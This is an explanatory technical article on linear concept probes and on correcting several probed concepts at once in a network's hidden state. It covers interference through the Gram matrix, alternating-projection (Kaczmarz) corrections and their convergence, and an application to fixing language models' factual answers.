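# Editing several probed concepts at once in a single hidden state

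## Concept probes and the edit for a single concept

A neural network computes its output in layers, each passing a list of numbers to the next. Researchers can often predict from these numbers whether the input has a property that people have a name for, such as whether a bird in a photograph has black wings or whether a chest X-ray shows edema (excess fluid, here in the lungs). The property is called a *concept*, and a simple classifier that predicts it from the numbers is called a *probe*. If a probe's prediction is wrong, a person can change the numbers until the prediction is right, then run the rest of the network on the changed numbers. For one concept, a short formula gives the smallest change that corrects the prediction. Correcting several concepts together is harder because a change for one usually disturbs the predictions for the others.

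### The hidden state

A network's *hidden state*, h, is the vector (an ordered list) of d numbers that it computes at one layer for one input. It can be pictured as a point in d-dimensional space, where d is often in the hundreds or thousands. An image classifier typically has one such vector per image at the layers near its output. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has one for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this vector as a shared channel to which each component of a layer adds its output.

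Individually, the d numbers rarely stand for single concepts, so a person usually can't just look up the number for edema and change it. A neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people, which researchers call polysemanticity. Many concepts show up more cleanly as *directions*, which are weighted combinations of all d numbers. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction researchers find for a concept may be only one of several structures that represent it.

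### Linear probes and their readings

A linear probe is the simplest tool for finding such a direction. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it to study the role of a network's intermediate layers, and observed that classes become easier to separate with a linear classifier the deeper the layer. The probe has one weight for each of the d numbers, which together form a vector w, and a constant b. Its *reading* is

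w·h + b

where w·h is the inner product: multiply each number in h by its weight and add up the results. For a yes-or-no concept, a positive reading means that the probe predicts the concept to be present, and a negative reading means that it predicts the concept to be absent.

Fitting a probe does not change the network. In *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) build a toxicity probe from a small set of contrasting prompts, for example a hundred pairs. One prompt in each pair leads a language model to write toxic text, and the other leads it to write harmless text. They record the hidden states and fit a logistic regression that tells the two groups apart.

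With many dimensions and few examples, a flat boundary can often separate the groups almost perfectly. If the separation is complete, logistic regression has no best answer, because multiplying w and b by ever larger factors keeps lowering its loss. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore add a penalty on the length of w and choose its strength on held-out examples. Across six language models and six datasets, their probes averaged 86.6 percent accuracy at the best layer, with about 99 percent on the Cities dataset and between 74 and 79 percent on one about hate speech. They also refitted probes after randomly dropping a fifth of the labelled examples. The typical cosine between two refitted directions was 0.90 with the tuned penalty and 0.81 with a preset one (a cosine of 1 would mean identical directions). A probe direction is thus an estimate that depends somewhat on the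 sample of examples used to fit it.

A successful probe is evidence that the hidden state contains information about the concept, but not that the network uses that information. Barez and colleagues recommend treating probe results as hypotheses to test by intervening on the hidden state.

### From a desired probability to a target

A person who corrects a concept usually thinks in terms of yes and no, or of probabilities, while the edit needs a number on the probe's own scale. Logistic regression converts a reading z into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The inverse of this function is the logit:

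logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The *target* t, the reading the person wants, is therefore the logit of the desired probability. A probability of 50 percent corresponds to a target of 0, 90 percent to 2.20, 99 percent to 4.60 and 99.99 percent to 9.21. Replacing a probability p with 1 − p changes only the sign of the target, so 10 percent corresponds to −2.20.

No finite reading gives a probability of exactly 1, so the edit needs another target for "present". Gao and colleagues use a probability of 0.9999 for present and 0.0001 for absent. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, face the same problem when they overwrite predicted attributes of birds. They use the 95th percentile of the concept's scores over the training set for present and the 5th for absent. Percentiles keep the target within the range that real inputs produce, which a fixed probability does not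 ensure. If the concept is a quantity, such as a severity score, and the probe is an ordinary linear regression, the desired value itself serves as the target.

### The smallest edit that sets one reading

Let δ be the *edit*, the vector that the person adds to h. The new reading is w·(h + δ) + b, and setting it equal to t gives

w·δ = t − w·h − b

The right-hand side is the *requested change* r, the gap between the target and the current reading.

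This is a single equation in d unknowns, so infinitely many edits satisfy it. To find the shortest, split δ into a part parallel to w and a part at right angles to w. The part at right angles has an inner product of zero with w. It makes the edit longer without moving the reading, so the shortest edit has no such part. What remains is a multiple of w, δ = c w, and substituting this into the equation gives c ||w||² = r, where ||w|| is the length of w. Hence

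δ = (t − w·h − b) w / ||w||²

The hidden states whose reading is exactly t form a hyperplane with d − 1 dimensions, perpendicular to w. The edit moves h along w to the nearest point on this hyperplane, a distance of |r| / ||w||.

For a two-dimensional example, let w = (3, 4), b = −9 and h = (1, 2). The reading is 3 + 8 − 9 = 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 88 percent. Suppose the person wants a reading of −3, or about 5 percent. Then r = −5, ||w||² = 25, and δ = −5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.6, −0.8), an edit of length 1. The new state is (0.4, 1.2), and its reading is 1.2 + 4.8 − 9 = −3.

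The same formula appears in work with different aims. Zhang and colleagues look for the smallest multiple of the unit vector w / ||w|| that brings the probability of toxicity below a chosen level. They obtain this edit, but leave the state unchanged if the probability is already low enough. For models that process images and text, *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) derives it as the smallest correction that raises a linear score back to a threshold. The only difference is a tiny constant added to the denominator for numerical safety. Researchers who erase a concept to see whether performance drops use h − (h·w) w / ||w||², which is the edit with the target set to b. For a probe with b = 0, this gives a reading of 0, or a probability of one half.

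Because the formula divides by ||w||, a probe with small weights needs a longer edit to produce the same change in reading. In the steering experiments of Gao and colleagues, the probes reached their extreme targets in every case, as expected from the algebra. The median length of the edit ranged from 3.6 to 12.4, depending on the dataset and on whether the concept was being added or removed, but the longest edit measured 249. The closed formula also requires a linear probe, so Gao and colleagues left a competing nonlinear probe out of their comparison of steered text, although its accuracy was close to that of their own.

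### Several concepts in one vector

*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) studies chest X-ray classifiers on two public collections of X-rays with fourteen yes-or-no attributes from radiologists' reports. The classifier has to predict one attribute, whether there is any finding at all, and the other thirteen serve as concepts. Suppose the probes predict that edema is present and fracture is absent, and a doctor using the classifier sees the opposite on both but agrees with the other eleven predictions. How hard it is to correct the two concepts depends on the design of the network.

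Edits are easy in a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts the concepts, one number each, and then computes its output from those numbers alone. Koh and colleagues built one that grades knee arthritis from X-rays using ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can overwrite that value, and the model recomputes the grade. She can also overwrite several values at once. In a simulation, supplying the true values of just two concepts reduced the typical error in the grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, from above 0.4 to about 0.3. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes the operation more generally: a user picks a subset of the concepts, up to some limit, and replaces their values before the second half of the model receives them, leaving all other concept values unchanged.

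An ordinary network has no separate slots of this kind. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) contrasts bottleneck models, which predict each concept from a dedicated component of the hidden state, with ordinary models, which tend to entangle the concepts in one representation. All thirteen probes on the doctor's classifier take the same d numbers as input. Moving the hidden state along the edema direction changes many of those numbers, and the fracture probe has weights on them too. Koh and colleagues saw this as a basic limitation of probing. Even when a linear combination of neurons predicted a concept well, it was unclear to them how to change that concept alone.

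Bottleneck models avoid the difficulty, but they require concept labels for the training data, and their output can depend only on what the listed concepts capture. Laguna and colleagues found that ordinary networks outperformed a bottleneck model on synthetic data where the concepts left out some of the relevant information. Their own method keeps the existing network and needs only a small labelled set to train a probe. It then searches for a nearby hidden state from which the probe predicts the doctor's values. The probe's predictions may be less reliable than a bottleneck model's, though. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to ordinary networks, the probes got 9 percent of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3 percent for the bottleneck models.

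The same problem arises in language models when a user wants to adjust several attributes of a text at once. Zhang and colleagues consider adding some concepts while removing others, with all the concept vectors applied to one hidden state.

### Notation and the demands on a joint edit

Editing k concepts uses k probes, with weight vectors w₁ to w_k, so the single equation for δ becomes a system of k equations.

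| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| h | hidden state before the edit | d numbers |
| W | the probe directions, stacked as rows | k × d |
| b, t | the probes' constants and the targets | k numbers each |
| r | requested change, r = t − Wh − b | k numbers |
| δ | edit, so that the new state is h + δ | d numbers |
| G | Gram matrix, G = WWᵀ, with the inner product w_i·w_j in row i and column j | k × k |

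Each w has length 1 unless stated otherwise. Dividing a weight vector by its length requires dividing b and t by the same number, including when t is a target taken from the logit. The single-concept edit is then δ = r w, and the entries of G are cosines, which measure how closely two directions align. They are 1 on the diagonal and between −1 and 1 elsewhere. For the doctor's two corrections, r is a list of two numbers, negative for edema and positive for fracture, and G is a 2 × 2 table whose only unknown is the cosine between the edema and fracture directions.

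A good edit δ has to hit every target, leave other readings unchanged and stay close to the original state. Hitting the targets means Wδ = r. Leaving other readings unchanged means u·δ = 0 for the direction u of any probe that the person isn't correcting, such as those for the eleven findings on which the doctor agrees.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call the two requirements *completeness*, how fully an edit transforms its target property, and *selectivity*, how little it affects the rest. They score an edit by the harmonic mean of the two, so that an edit that does nothing scores badly despite being perfectly selective. They test edits on the language model BERT as it chooses a verb after a phrase such as "the boy with the keys". An edit should switch the subject from singular to plural without altering what the hidden state contains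 about the number of the other noun. They judge the result with separate probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the edit. This matters because an edit that solves Wδ = r satisfies its own probes by construction. Every method they tried traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable at all layers. Methods that set a property to a new value did better than methods that erase it.

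The edit should be small, usually as measured by its length ||δ||, for two reasons. First, when there are fewer concepts than dimensions, the equations Wδ = r have infinitely many solutions if they have any, so we need a criterion for choosing one. Second, the network's later layers were trained on hidden states that arise from real inputs, so a state far from all of these can give the target reading on every probe and still lead to an unintended output.

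## How an edit for one concept moves the readings of others

Each of the doctor's two corrections, one for edema and one for fracture, has a single-concept edit that brings the reading to its target when applied alone. Adding both edits to the hidden state brings both readings to their targets only if the two probe directions are at right angles.

### Interference and the Gram matrix

Suppose a person adds a multiple of the first probe's direction, a w₁, to the hidden state. The second probe's reading goes from w₂·h + b₂ to w₂·(h + a w₁) + b₂, which is a change of

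a (w₁·w₂)

When an edit for one concept changes the reading of a second, that change is called the *interference* of the first edit with the second concept. It does not depend on the hidden state h or the second probe's bias b₂, so it is the same for every input. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.3, an edit that raises the first reading by 2 also raises the second by 0.6.

With k concepts, the sum of the single-concept edits is r₁w₁ + … + r_k w_k, or Wᵀr. It changes the readings by W(Wᵀr) = Gr, when the person asked for r. For concept i, this means

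change in reading i = r_i + the sum of (w_i·w_j) r_j over all other concepts j

The second part is the interference from the other k − 1 edits. It is zero for every possible request only if every off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is zero. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for *steering*, which means adding directions to a language model's hidden states to change its behaviour. They want to shift several values expressed in the model's answers at once, and call the interference spillover.

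Small cosines can add up, and the resulting error depends on the requested changes as well as on the directions. Suppose thirteen unit directions all have a cosine of 0.1 with one another. An edit meant to raise every reading by 1 raises each by 1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2.2. An edit meant to raise seven readings by 1 and lower the other six by 1 changes them by +1.0 and −0.8, because most of the interference cancels.

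### Two probes with a cosine of 0.6

Let A and B be probes whose unit directions have a cosine of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. In two dimensions, we can take w_A = (1, 0), w_B = (0.6, 0.8), both constants equal to 0, and h = (−1, 1.375). Probe A then reads −1 and probe B reads 0.5. The person wants A to read +1 and B to read −0.5, so the requested change is r = (2, −1).

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
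| Reading before the edit | −1 | 0.5 |
| Change from A's edit, 2w_A | +2 | +1.2 |
| Change from B's edit, −w_B | −0.6 | −1 |
| Reading after both edits | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Target | 1 | −0.5 |

A's reading crosses zero but stops short of its target. B's reading rises by 0.2 instead of falling by 1, because A's edit raises it more than B's own edit lowers it.

A stronger edit doesn't help. Multiplying both requested changes by a factor c changes the readings of A and B by 1.4c and 0.2c. With c = 1.43, A reaches its target, but B rises to about 0.79. B reaches its target of −0.5 only with c = −5, which moves A to −8. Pan and colleagues make the same point about steering, where more strength amplifies the intended effect and the leakage in proportion.

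A common factor works only if r is an eigenvector of G, meaning that Gr is a multiple of r. Here the eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.6, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.4. A request to raise both readings by the same amount therefore moves them 1.6 times as far as requested, while a request for equal and opposite changes moves them only 40 percent of the way. The request (2, −1) is 0.5 × (1, 1) + 1.5 × (1, −1), so most of it lies along (1, −1), the direction that the summed edits weaken. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue is the *condition number* κ, which is 4 here and would be 19 at a cosine of 0.9.

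### Why probe directions overlap

Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of around 1/√d, or about 0.03 for a hidden state with 1,000 dimensions. Probe directions often overlap far more than this.

An edit for one concept can move the readings of others partly because concepts co-occur in the training examples. To test this, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, generated images of shapes with different colours and textures. They trained one network on images where every combination was equally likely, another where only triangles were red, and a third where red and triangle always occurred together. The red and triangle probes showed no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, their cosine was close to that between two probes for the same concept. Mutually exclusive concepts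 often had negative cosines, so an edit towards red was also an edit away from blue and green.

In a collection of celebrity portraits, beards and neckties often appear together because both are common in pictures of men. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fitted directions for such attributes and found that concepts that often appeared together had similar directions. When they added the necktie direction to an image generator's internal representation, the portraits gained moustaches and eyeglasses as well as neckties.

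Correlated labels can produce overlapping directions even if the network stores the concepts at right angles. Suppose concept 1 adds 1 to the first number in the hidden state, and concept 2 adds 1 to the second. Each is present in half of the examples, and 80 percent of the examples with one also have the other. A common way to find a concept's direction is to subtract the mean hidden state without the concept from the mean with it. This gives (1, 0.6) for concept 1 and (0.6, 1) for concept 2, with a cosine of 0.88 rather than 0. Fitting a classifier can also produce overlapping directions. If the first number is noisy, the second provides additional evidence about concept 1, so the fit gives it some weight.

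In *ConceptBasis*, Zhou and Gerych (2026) measured how much co-occurrence contributes to the overlap between directions for 256 visual concepts. When they computed each direction as a difference of means, the root-mean-square cosine between directions was 0.171. It fell to 0.111 when they estimated all the directions in one regression, which controls for the other labels. Random directions in their 256-dimensional space would give about 0.06. Co-occurrence therefore accounted for a substantial part of the overlap but not all of it, although the regression could not control for concepts outside their list. *Signatures of Steerability* warns of the same problem in language models, where a direction from a limited set of contrasting examples may pick up other factors that co-occur in them.

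Editing a hidden state for one concept can also change the readings of other concepts. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) links this contamination to *superposition*, the representation of many concepts in overlapping parts of the same space.

Superposition makes concepts' directions overlap regardless of the labels. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and networks appear to represent many more concepts than that. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) define superposition as the case where each concept's direction has a non-zero inner product with at least one other, but each concept's value can still be recovered. Superposition researchers often call the non-zero inner product itself "interference", a definition that *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*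 (2026) takes from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with five concepts in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form an equilateral triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a separate axis. The Gram matrix has −0.5 for each pair within the triangle, −1 for heads and tails, and 0 for pairs from different games. Raising the rock reading by 1 therefore lowers paper and scissors by 0.5 each and does not change heads or tails. A state of a thousand numbers has plenty of room for a doctor's thirteen probes to be orthogonal, but the network has to fit all its other concepts into the same space.

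Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental overlap from structural overlap. Marine biology and abstract algebra may share dimensions merely because they rarely come up together, whereas the days of the week may share them because they are related. Word statistics can explain part of the structural overlap. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, show that words close together in a hierarchy of meanings, such as "bird" and "animal", co-occur more often in text. In their model of word vectors, the inner product between two words shrinks with each step between them in the hierarchy. The curve they fitted for a small tree of organisms falls to about 29 percent of its previous value with each step, which implies a cosine of 0.29 between "bird" and "animal".

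Such overlap can help a network. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The direction for "December" overlapped with the direction for "Christmas", so the presence of one word helped the network reconstruct the other. The same overlap makes it harder to edit only one of the two concepts, because changing one also moves the reading of the other.

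The cosine between two concepts' directions can also change with the method researchers use to fit them. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compares a classifier's weights with the difference of means. In its two-dimensional example, the concept moves points horizontally while unrelated noise spreads them diagonally. The difference of means stays horizontal, but the classifier's weight vector turns away from the noise because this separates the groups better. In image networks, the classifiers also separated examples better, while the differences of means aligned better with the change that adding the concept produced. Pan and colleagues found that, for the same values in the same model, classifier directions were nearly orthogonal while difference-of-means directions overlapped heavily.

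### Correlated labels, overlapping directions and dependent concepts

When researchers call two concepts entangled, they may mean that their labels correlate in a dataset, that their directions overlap in the network, or that one concept depends on the other in the world. Each can occur without the other two.

Prieto and colleagues isolated the effect of correlated labels by generating twelve artificial features that had no meaning and did not imply one another. The correlations were arranged in a ring, so that neighbouring features tended to occur together. Networks with only a few dimensions reproduced the ring in their feature directions. With twelve dimensions, the network gave each feature its own orthogonal direction, although the correlations in the data were the same.

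Editing one concept can change the readings of others just because their directions overlap. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three concepts in a two-dimensional space. Their labels are uncorrelated and no concept depends on another, but three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other, so editing one concept always affects at least one of the others.

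One concept can also depend on another without their directions overlapping or their labels correlating. For example, anything that is a bird rather than a fish must be an animal. In Nava and Wyart's model, however, "animal" is one step from both "bird" and "fish", so it has the same inner product with each and zero inner product with the difference, bird minus fish. Moving along this difference changes the kind of animal without changing the animal reading. The labels are also uncorrelated if birds score +1, fish −1 and everything else 0, and there are as many birds as fish. In real word vectors, the directions are only approximately orthogonal.

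How to handle interference depends on its cause. More balanced examples can remove an accidental correlation between labels, but they can't add dimensions to a crowded hidden state. If the concepts depend on each other in the world, some movement in the second reading may be right. For example, an edit that changes a pictured plant to a bird should also change the reading for "animal".

### What cosines leave out

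The Gram matrix fully determines how the summed edits change the readings, but not how much an overlap matters when the network processes ordinary inputs. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) argue in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that this also depends on how often and how strongly the concepts are active together.

They study *sparse autoencoders*, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary: z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where most of the weights z are zero for any one input. For two unit directions, they define the *effective interference* as

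I_ij = (d_i·d_j) × π_ij × M_ij

where π_ij is the share of inputs on which both weights are non-zero, and M_ij is the average product of the two weights on those inputs. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 that is active together on 1 percent of inputs, with an average product of 4, scores 0.024. A pair with a cosine of only 0.1 that is active together on half of the inputs, with the same product, scores 0.2. A positive score means that the two contributions reinforce each other in the sum, and a negative score means that they partly cancel.

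In experiments on a small language model, Pythia-160M, Costa and Tolooshams trained dictionaries of 16,384 directions, with about 40 active at a time. The overall squared cosines rose during training, while squared effective interference fell from its peak. In the most constrained design, pairs that were often active together ended up close to right angles, and other pairs remained free to overlap. Costa and Tolooshams' analysis of two active directions suggests this happens because a small training step tends to push two directions towards a right angle when both contribute to the same input. Pairs that are never active together don't receive this direct push.

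Less constrained designs kept more of the reinforcing overlap. This was clearest when the autoencoder used one vector, w_i, to read a feature from the hidden state and another, d_i, to write it back. Many pairs of features that were often active together had overlapping writing directions, but w_i·d_j stayed close to zero, so adding d_j hardly changed the reading of feature i. Anyone judging by the cosine between the two writing directions would have overestimated the interference. The effect of any edit on a concept's reading depends on the inner product between the added vector and the vector that reads the concept.

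Effective interference is an average over data, so it cannot replace the Gram matrix in planning an edit. Two probes with a cosine of 0.6 interfere just as much even if their concepts never occur together. An edit can also activate both concepts at once, and an overlap that was harmless on real inputs can then cause interference. Costa and Tolooshams also caution that the sign of effective interference does not show whether it helps or harms the model's behaviour.

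Cosines are also poor predictors of behaviour. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three language models towards about fifty behaviours each and had another model score the texts on 67 behaviours. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several other similarity measures explained 23 percent. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever of the two behaviours is steered, while the side effects often differ. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs like this, depending on the model.

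## Correcting concepts one after another

Summed edits miss their targets because both are calculated from the original state, even though each edit changes the other concept's probe reading. *Sequential correction* edits one concept, reads the probes again, and then calculates the edit for the next. Every step uses the single-concept formula, and the last concept corrected always reaches its target exactly. The earlier ones usually don't, because each later edit moves them again.

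### One pass over two concepts

Take probes A and B again, with a cosine of 0.6, readings of −1 and 0.5, and targets of 1 and −0.5.

| | A first: reading of A | A first: reading of B | B first: reading of A | B first: reading of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| After the first edit | 1 | 1.7 | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| After the second edit | −0.32 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.06 |

If A is edited first, the edit raises B to 1.7, so B's edit has to lower B by 2.2 instead of 1. This lowers A by 0.6 × 2.2 = 1.32, and A ends on the wrong side of zero. In the opposite order, B's edit lowers A to −1.6. A's edit then has to raise A by 2.6, which raises B by 1.56. B ends at 1.06, further from its target than before either edit.

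The same steps work for any two unit probes with cosine c. A's edit moves B by c r_A, which leaves B with r_B − c r_A still to go. Making up this amount pushes A off its target by

error in A = c (r_B − c r_A)

In the opposite order, the error is in B and equals c (r_A − c r_B). The two final states differ by c (r_B w_A − r_A w_B). For probes with different directions, this difference is zero only if c is zero or the person requested no change to either concept. Otherwise the result depends on the order, an effect Ogasawara and colleagues have measured experimentally.

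Correcting two concepts in turn, once each, isn't always better than adding their edits together. Adding the edits for A and B left A 0.6 below its target and B 1.2 above. Correcting A and then B removed B's error but more than doubled A's.

With k concepts, let s_i be the change that the edit for concept i makes to its own reading. It equals the requested change minus the interference from the edits already made:

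s_i = r_i − the sum of (w_i·w_j) s_j over all earlier concepts j

The final error in concept i is the sum of (w_i·w_j) s_j over all later concepts j. In the example of thirteen probes with pairwise cosines of 0.1, each reading should rise by 1. The first edit raises its reading by 1, the second needs to add only 0.9, the third 0.81, and so on. At the end, the first reading has risen by 1.65 and the last by exactly 1. Adding thirteen full-size edits at once raised every reading by 2.2.

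### Repeating the pass

The corrections can be repeated in sweeps, each correcting A and then B. Over the first five sweeps, A's reading at the end of each sweep is −0.32, 0.52, 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98, while B returns to −0.5 at the end of every sweep. In the example with thirteen probes, a second sweep brings every reading within 0.08 of its target.

This procedure is the Kaczmarz method for solving systems of linear equations. Stefan Kaczmarz, a Polish mathematician, published it in German in 1937, and an English translation appeared only in 1993. His update takes one equation at a time and moves the current point to the nearest point that satisfies it. For the equation w_i·x = t_i − b_i, this update is the single-concept edit for concept i. Sznajder (2015), in *Kaczmarz Algorithm Revisited*, recounts that the method attracted little notice until several authors returned to it around 1950.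 In 1970, Gordon, Bender and Herman rediscovered it for tomography, which reconstructs the inside of a body from X-ray measurements, and the first medical scanner used it two years later.

The states at which A reads 1 form one hyperplane, and the states at which B reads −0.5 form another. Each edit projects the hidden state onto one of them, so the state zigzags between the two towards a point where they meet. This is called the method of *alternating projections*. In *Iterated Products of Projections in Hilbert Space*, Netyanun and Solmon (2006) attribute the convergence proof for two subspaces to von Neumann in 1933 and the first proof for any finite number of subspaces to Halperin in 1962.

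Sznajder credits Kaczmarz with showing convergence for square systems with a unique solution, but Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, report that he called convergence geometrically obvious and gave no proof. A hidden state usually has far more dimensions than there are probes, so many states satisfy all the equations, and a result for unique solutions doesn't cover this case. Tanabe (1971), in *Projection method for solving a singular system of linear equations*, showed that the method works here too.

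If at least one state meets all the targets, the sweeps converge to the one nearest the original state, which is the joint projection. Every step adds a multiple of a probe direction, so the total edit, like the shortest edit for a single concept, has no component perpendicular to all the probe directions. The starting order therefore changes the intermediate states but not the limit. In the example, both orders converge to (1, −1.375), where A reads 1 and B reads −0.5.

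Sweeps can't meet all the targets when the targets are incompatible. For example, if two probes share a direction but have different targets, every sweep ends exactly on the target of the probe corrected last.

Repeating the summed edits can also reduce the errors they leave. In 1938, Gianfranco Cimmino proposed reflecting the current point across every hyperplane and averaging the reflections. For two concepts with equal weights, this average is the state that the summed edits produce. The original errors of −2 in A and 1 in B become −0.6 and 1.2 after one round, then −0.72 and 0.36 after the second, which is 36 percent of each original error. With more than two concepts, Cimmino's equal-weight step is smaller than the sum, at 2/k of it for k concepts. Repeating the full sum for the thirteen probes would instead overshoot by 1.2, then undershoot by 1.44, and the errors would keep growing.

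### How many sweeps it takes

Suppose a sweep over A and B has just ended, with B on target and A off by e. Correcting A moves B by −ce. Correcting B then moves A by c²e, so the next sweep ends with B on target and A off by c²e. Each further sweep therefore multiplies the error by c².

| Cosine c | Condition number κ | Factor per sweep, c² | Sweeps for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 1 |
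| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.36 | 5 |
| 0.87 | 14 | 0.76 | 17 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.90 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.98 | 230 |

The first sweep is different because it can start from anywhere. Badea, Grivaux and Müller (2010), in *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections*, report that in the worst case the distance to the solution after n sweeps is exactly c^(2n−1) times the original distance. They credit the upper bound to Aronszajn and the proof that it is exact to Kayalar and Weinert. The first sweep therefore leaves at most c times the original distance. In the example with A first, the distance falls from 3.40 to 1.65 after the first sweep and to 0.59 after the second.

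For three or more probes, the angles between pairs no longer determine the speed of convergence (Badea and colleagues). Yu and Diakonikolas construct a family of examples that resembles the triangle of rock, paper and scissors directions, with each direction tilted slightly out of the plane. At a tilt of about 6 degrees, every pair has a cosine of −0.485. Two probes with that cosine would need four sweeps to reduce the error a hundredfold, but the three together can need 76, because in the slowest case each sweep removes only about 6 percent of the error. This slowness is reflected in the condition number, which is about 50 here, but not in the individual cosines.

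Yu and Diakonikolas also prove a convergence bound that is easy to calculate from the Gram matrix G. Let S be the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs of probes, and λ the smallest eigenvalue of G. If no probe direction is a combination of the others, each sweep multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most S / (S + λ). For the thirteen probes with cosines of 0.1, S is 0.78 and λ is 0.9, so each sweep cuts the squared distance by more than half.

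Their sharper bounds depend on the order of the probes, since order can change how fast the corrections converge when there are more than two. Choosing the next probe at random is popular, partly because it is easier to analyse, but it can be slower. For two probes with a cosine of 0.6 and B already on target, two updates in the fixed order (A, then B) leave 13 percent of the squared distance. Two random updates leave 46 percent on average, since the second may repeat the first.

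### Two edits to a language model's answer

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) applied a single pass of two edits to language models that were about to answer a factual question wrongly. To choose its next token, a language model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the inner product of its final hidden state with that token's output vector. This score is called a *logit*, and the token with the highest logit ranks first. Each output vector works like a linear probe with a constant of zero, and changing one token's score also changes the scores of tokens whose vectors overlap with its own.

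They tested eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions from the PopQA dataset. Three worked examples preceded each question. A question counted as a failure if another token containing a letter or digit scored at least as high as the first token of the correct answer. Each model failed on between 358 and 426 questions.

The answer edit changes the final hidden state until its reading along the correct token's unit direction equals the median reading from the model's successful cases. The rival edit does the same for the strongest competing token, using the median reading of rivals in successful cases. The combined version applies the answer edit first, then the rival edit. Ruscio and Thompson then checked how often the correct token ranked first.

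| Edit, with median targets | Range over eight models | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 83.0–92.2% | 84.9% |
| Rival only | 2.6–7.6% | 7.3% |
| Answer, then rival | 85.6–96.7% | 90.5% |
| Random direction, same length as answer edit | 0–0.6% | 0.6% |

When the answer edit failed on its own, the original rival was nearly always still ahead afterwards. Ruscio and Thompson could calculate this from the unedited state by adding the shift caused by the overlap to the rival's original score and comparing the result with the answer's new score. A rival with a high enough score stays ahead even without any overlap. By this calculation, the rival would stay ahead in 7 to 16 percent of failures, and the edit recovered none of them. At most four other cases per model failed, because of a third token or a tie.

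The second edit then disturbs the first in the way the two-probe derivation predicts. If T_a and T_b are the two targets, and c is the cosine between the answer and rival directions, the answer's final reading is

T_a + c (T_b − the rival's reading after the answer edit)

The second term is the leftover error. At the median targets, the rival edit still raised recovery in all eight models, by 1.0 to 7.9 percentage points on the same questions, and the gain was statistically significant in six of them.

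With both targets at the upper quartile of successes, the second step, which edits the rival, lowered recovery in two models, from 96.5 to 94.1 percent in Llama-3.2-1B and from 95.3 to 93.5 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. The rival edit shifts the answer's reading through the overlap. It also moves the rival's reading to its target whether that reading starts above or below it. If the rival starts below a high target, the edit raises its reading and makes the wrong token more likely.

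In later runs on five Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, Ruscio and Thompson allowed the rival edit only to lower a reading, a simple one-sided target. At the median targets, the two edits together recovered 4.4 to 20.3 points more than the answer edit alone. The two losses occurred in other models, so this result doesn't establish that the restriction would have prevented them.

The edits require knowing the correct answer, so they test what a change to the final state can do but cannot fix unknown errors. They also act only on the first token. On Llama-3.1-8B, the complete answer was correct in 38.0 percent of the failures after the answer edit alone and 36.9 percent after both edits, even though the second edit made more first tokens correct.

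### When one pass is enough

After one pass over two concepts, the error left in the first concept is the size of the second edit times the cosine of the angle between the two probe directions. Whoever makes the edits can calculate this error before changing the hidden state and compare it with the error they are willing to accept.

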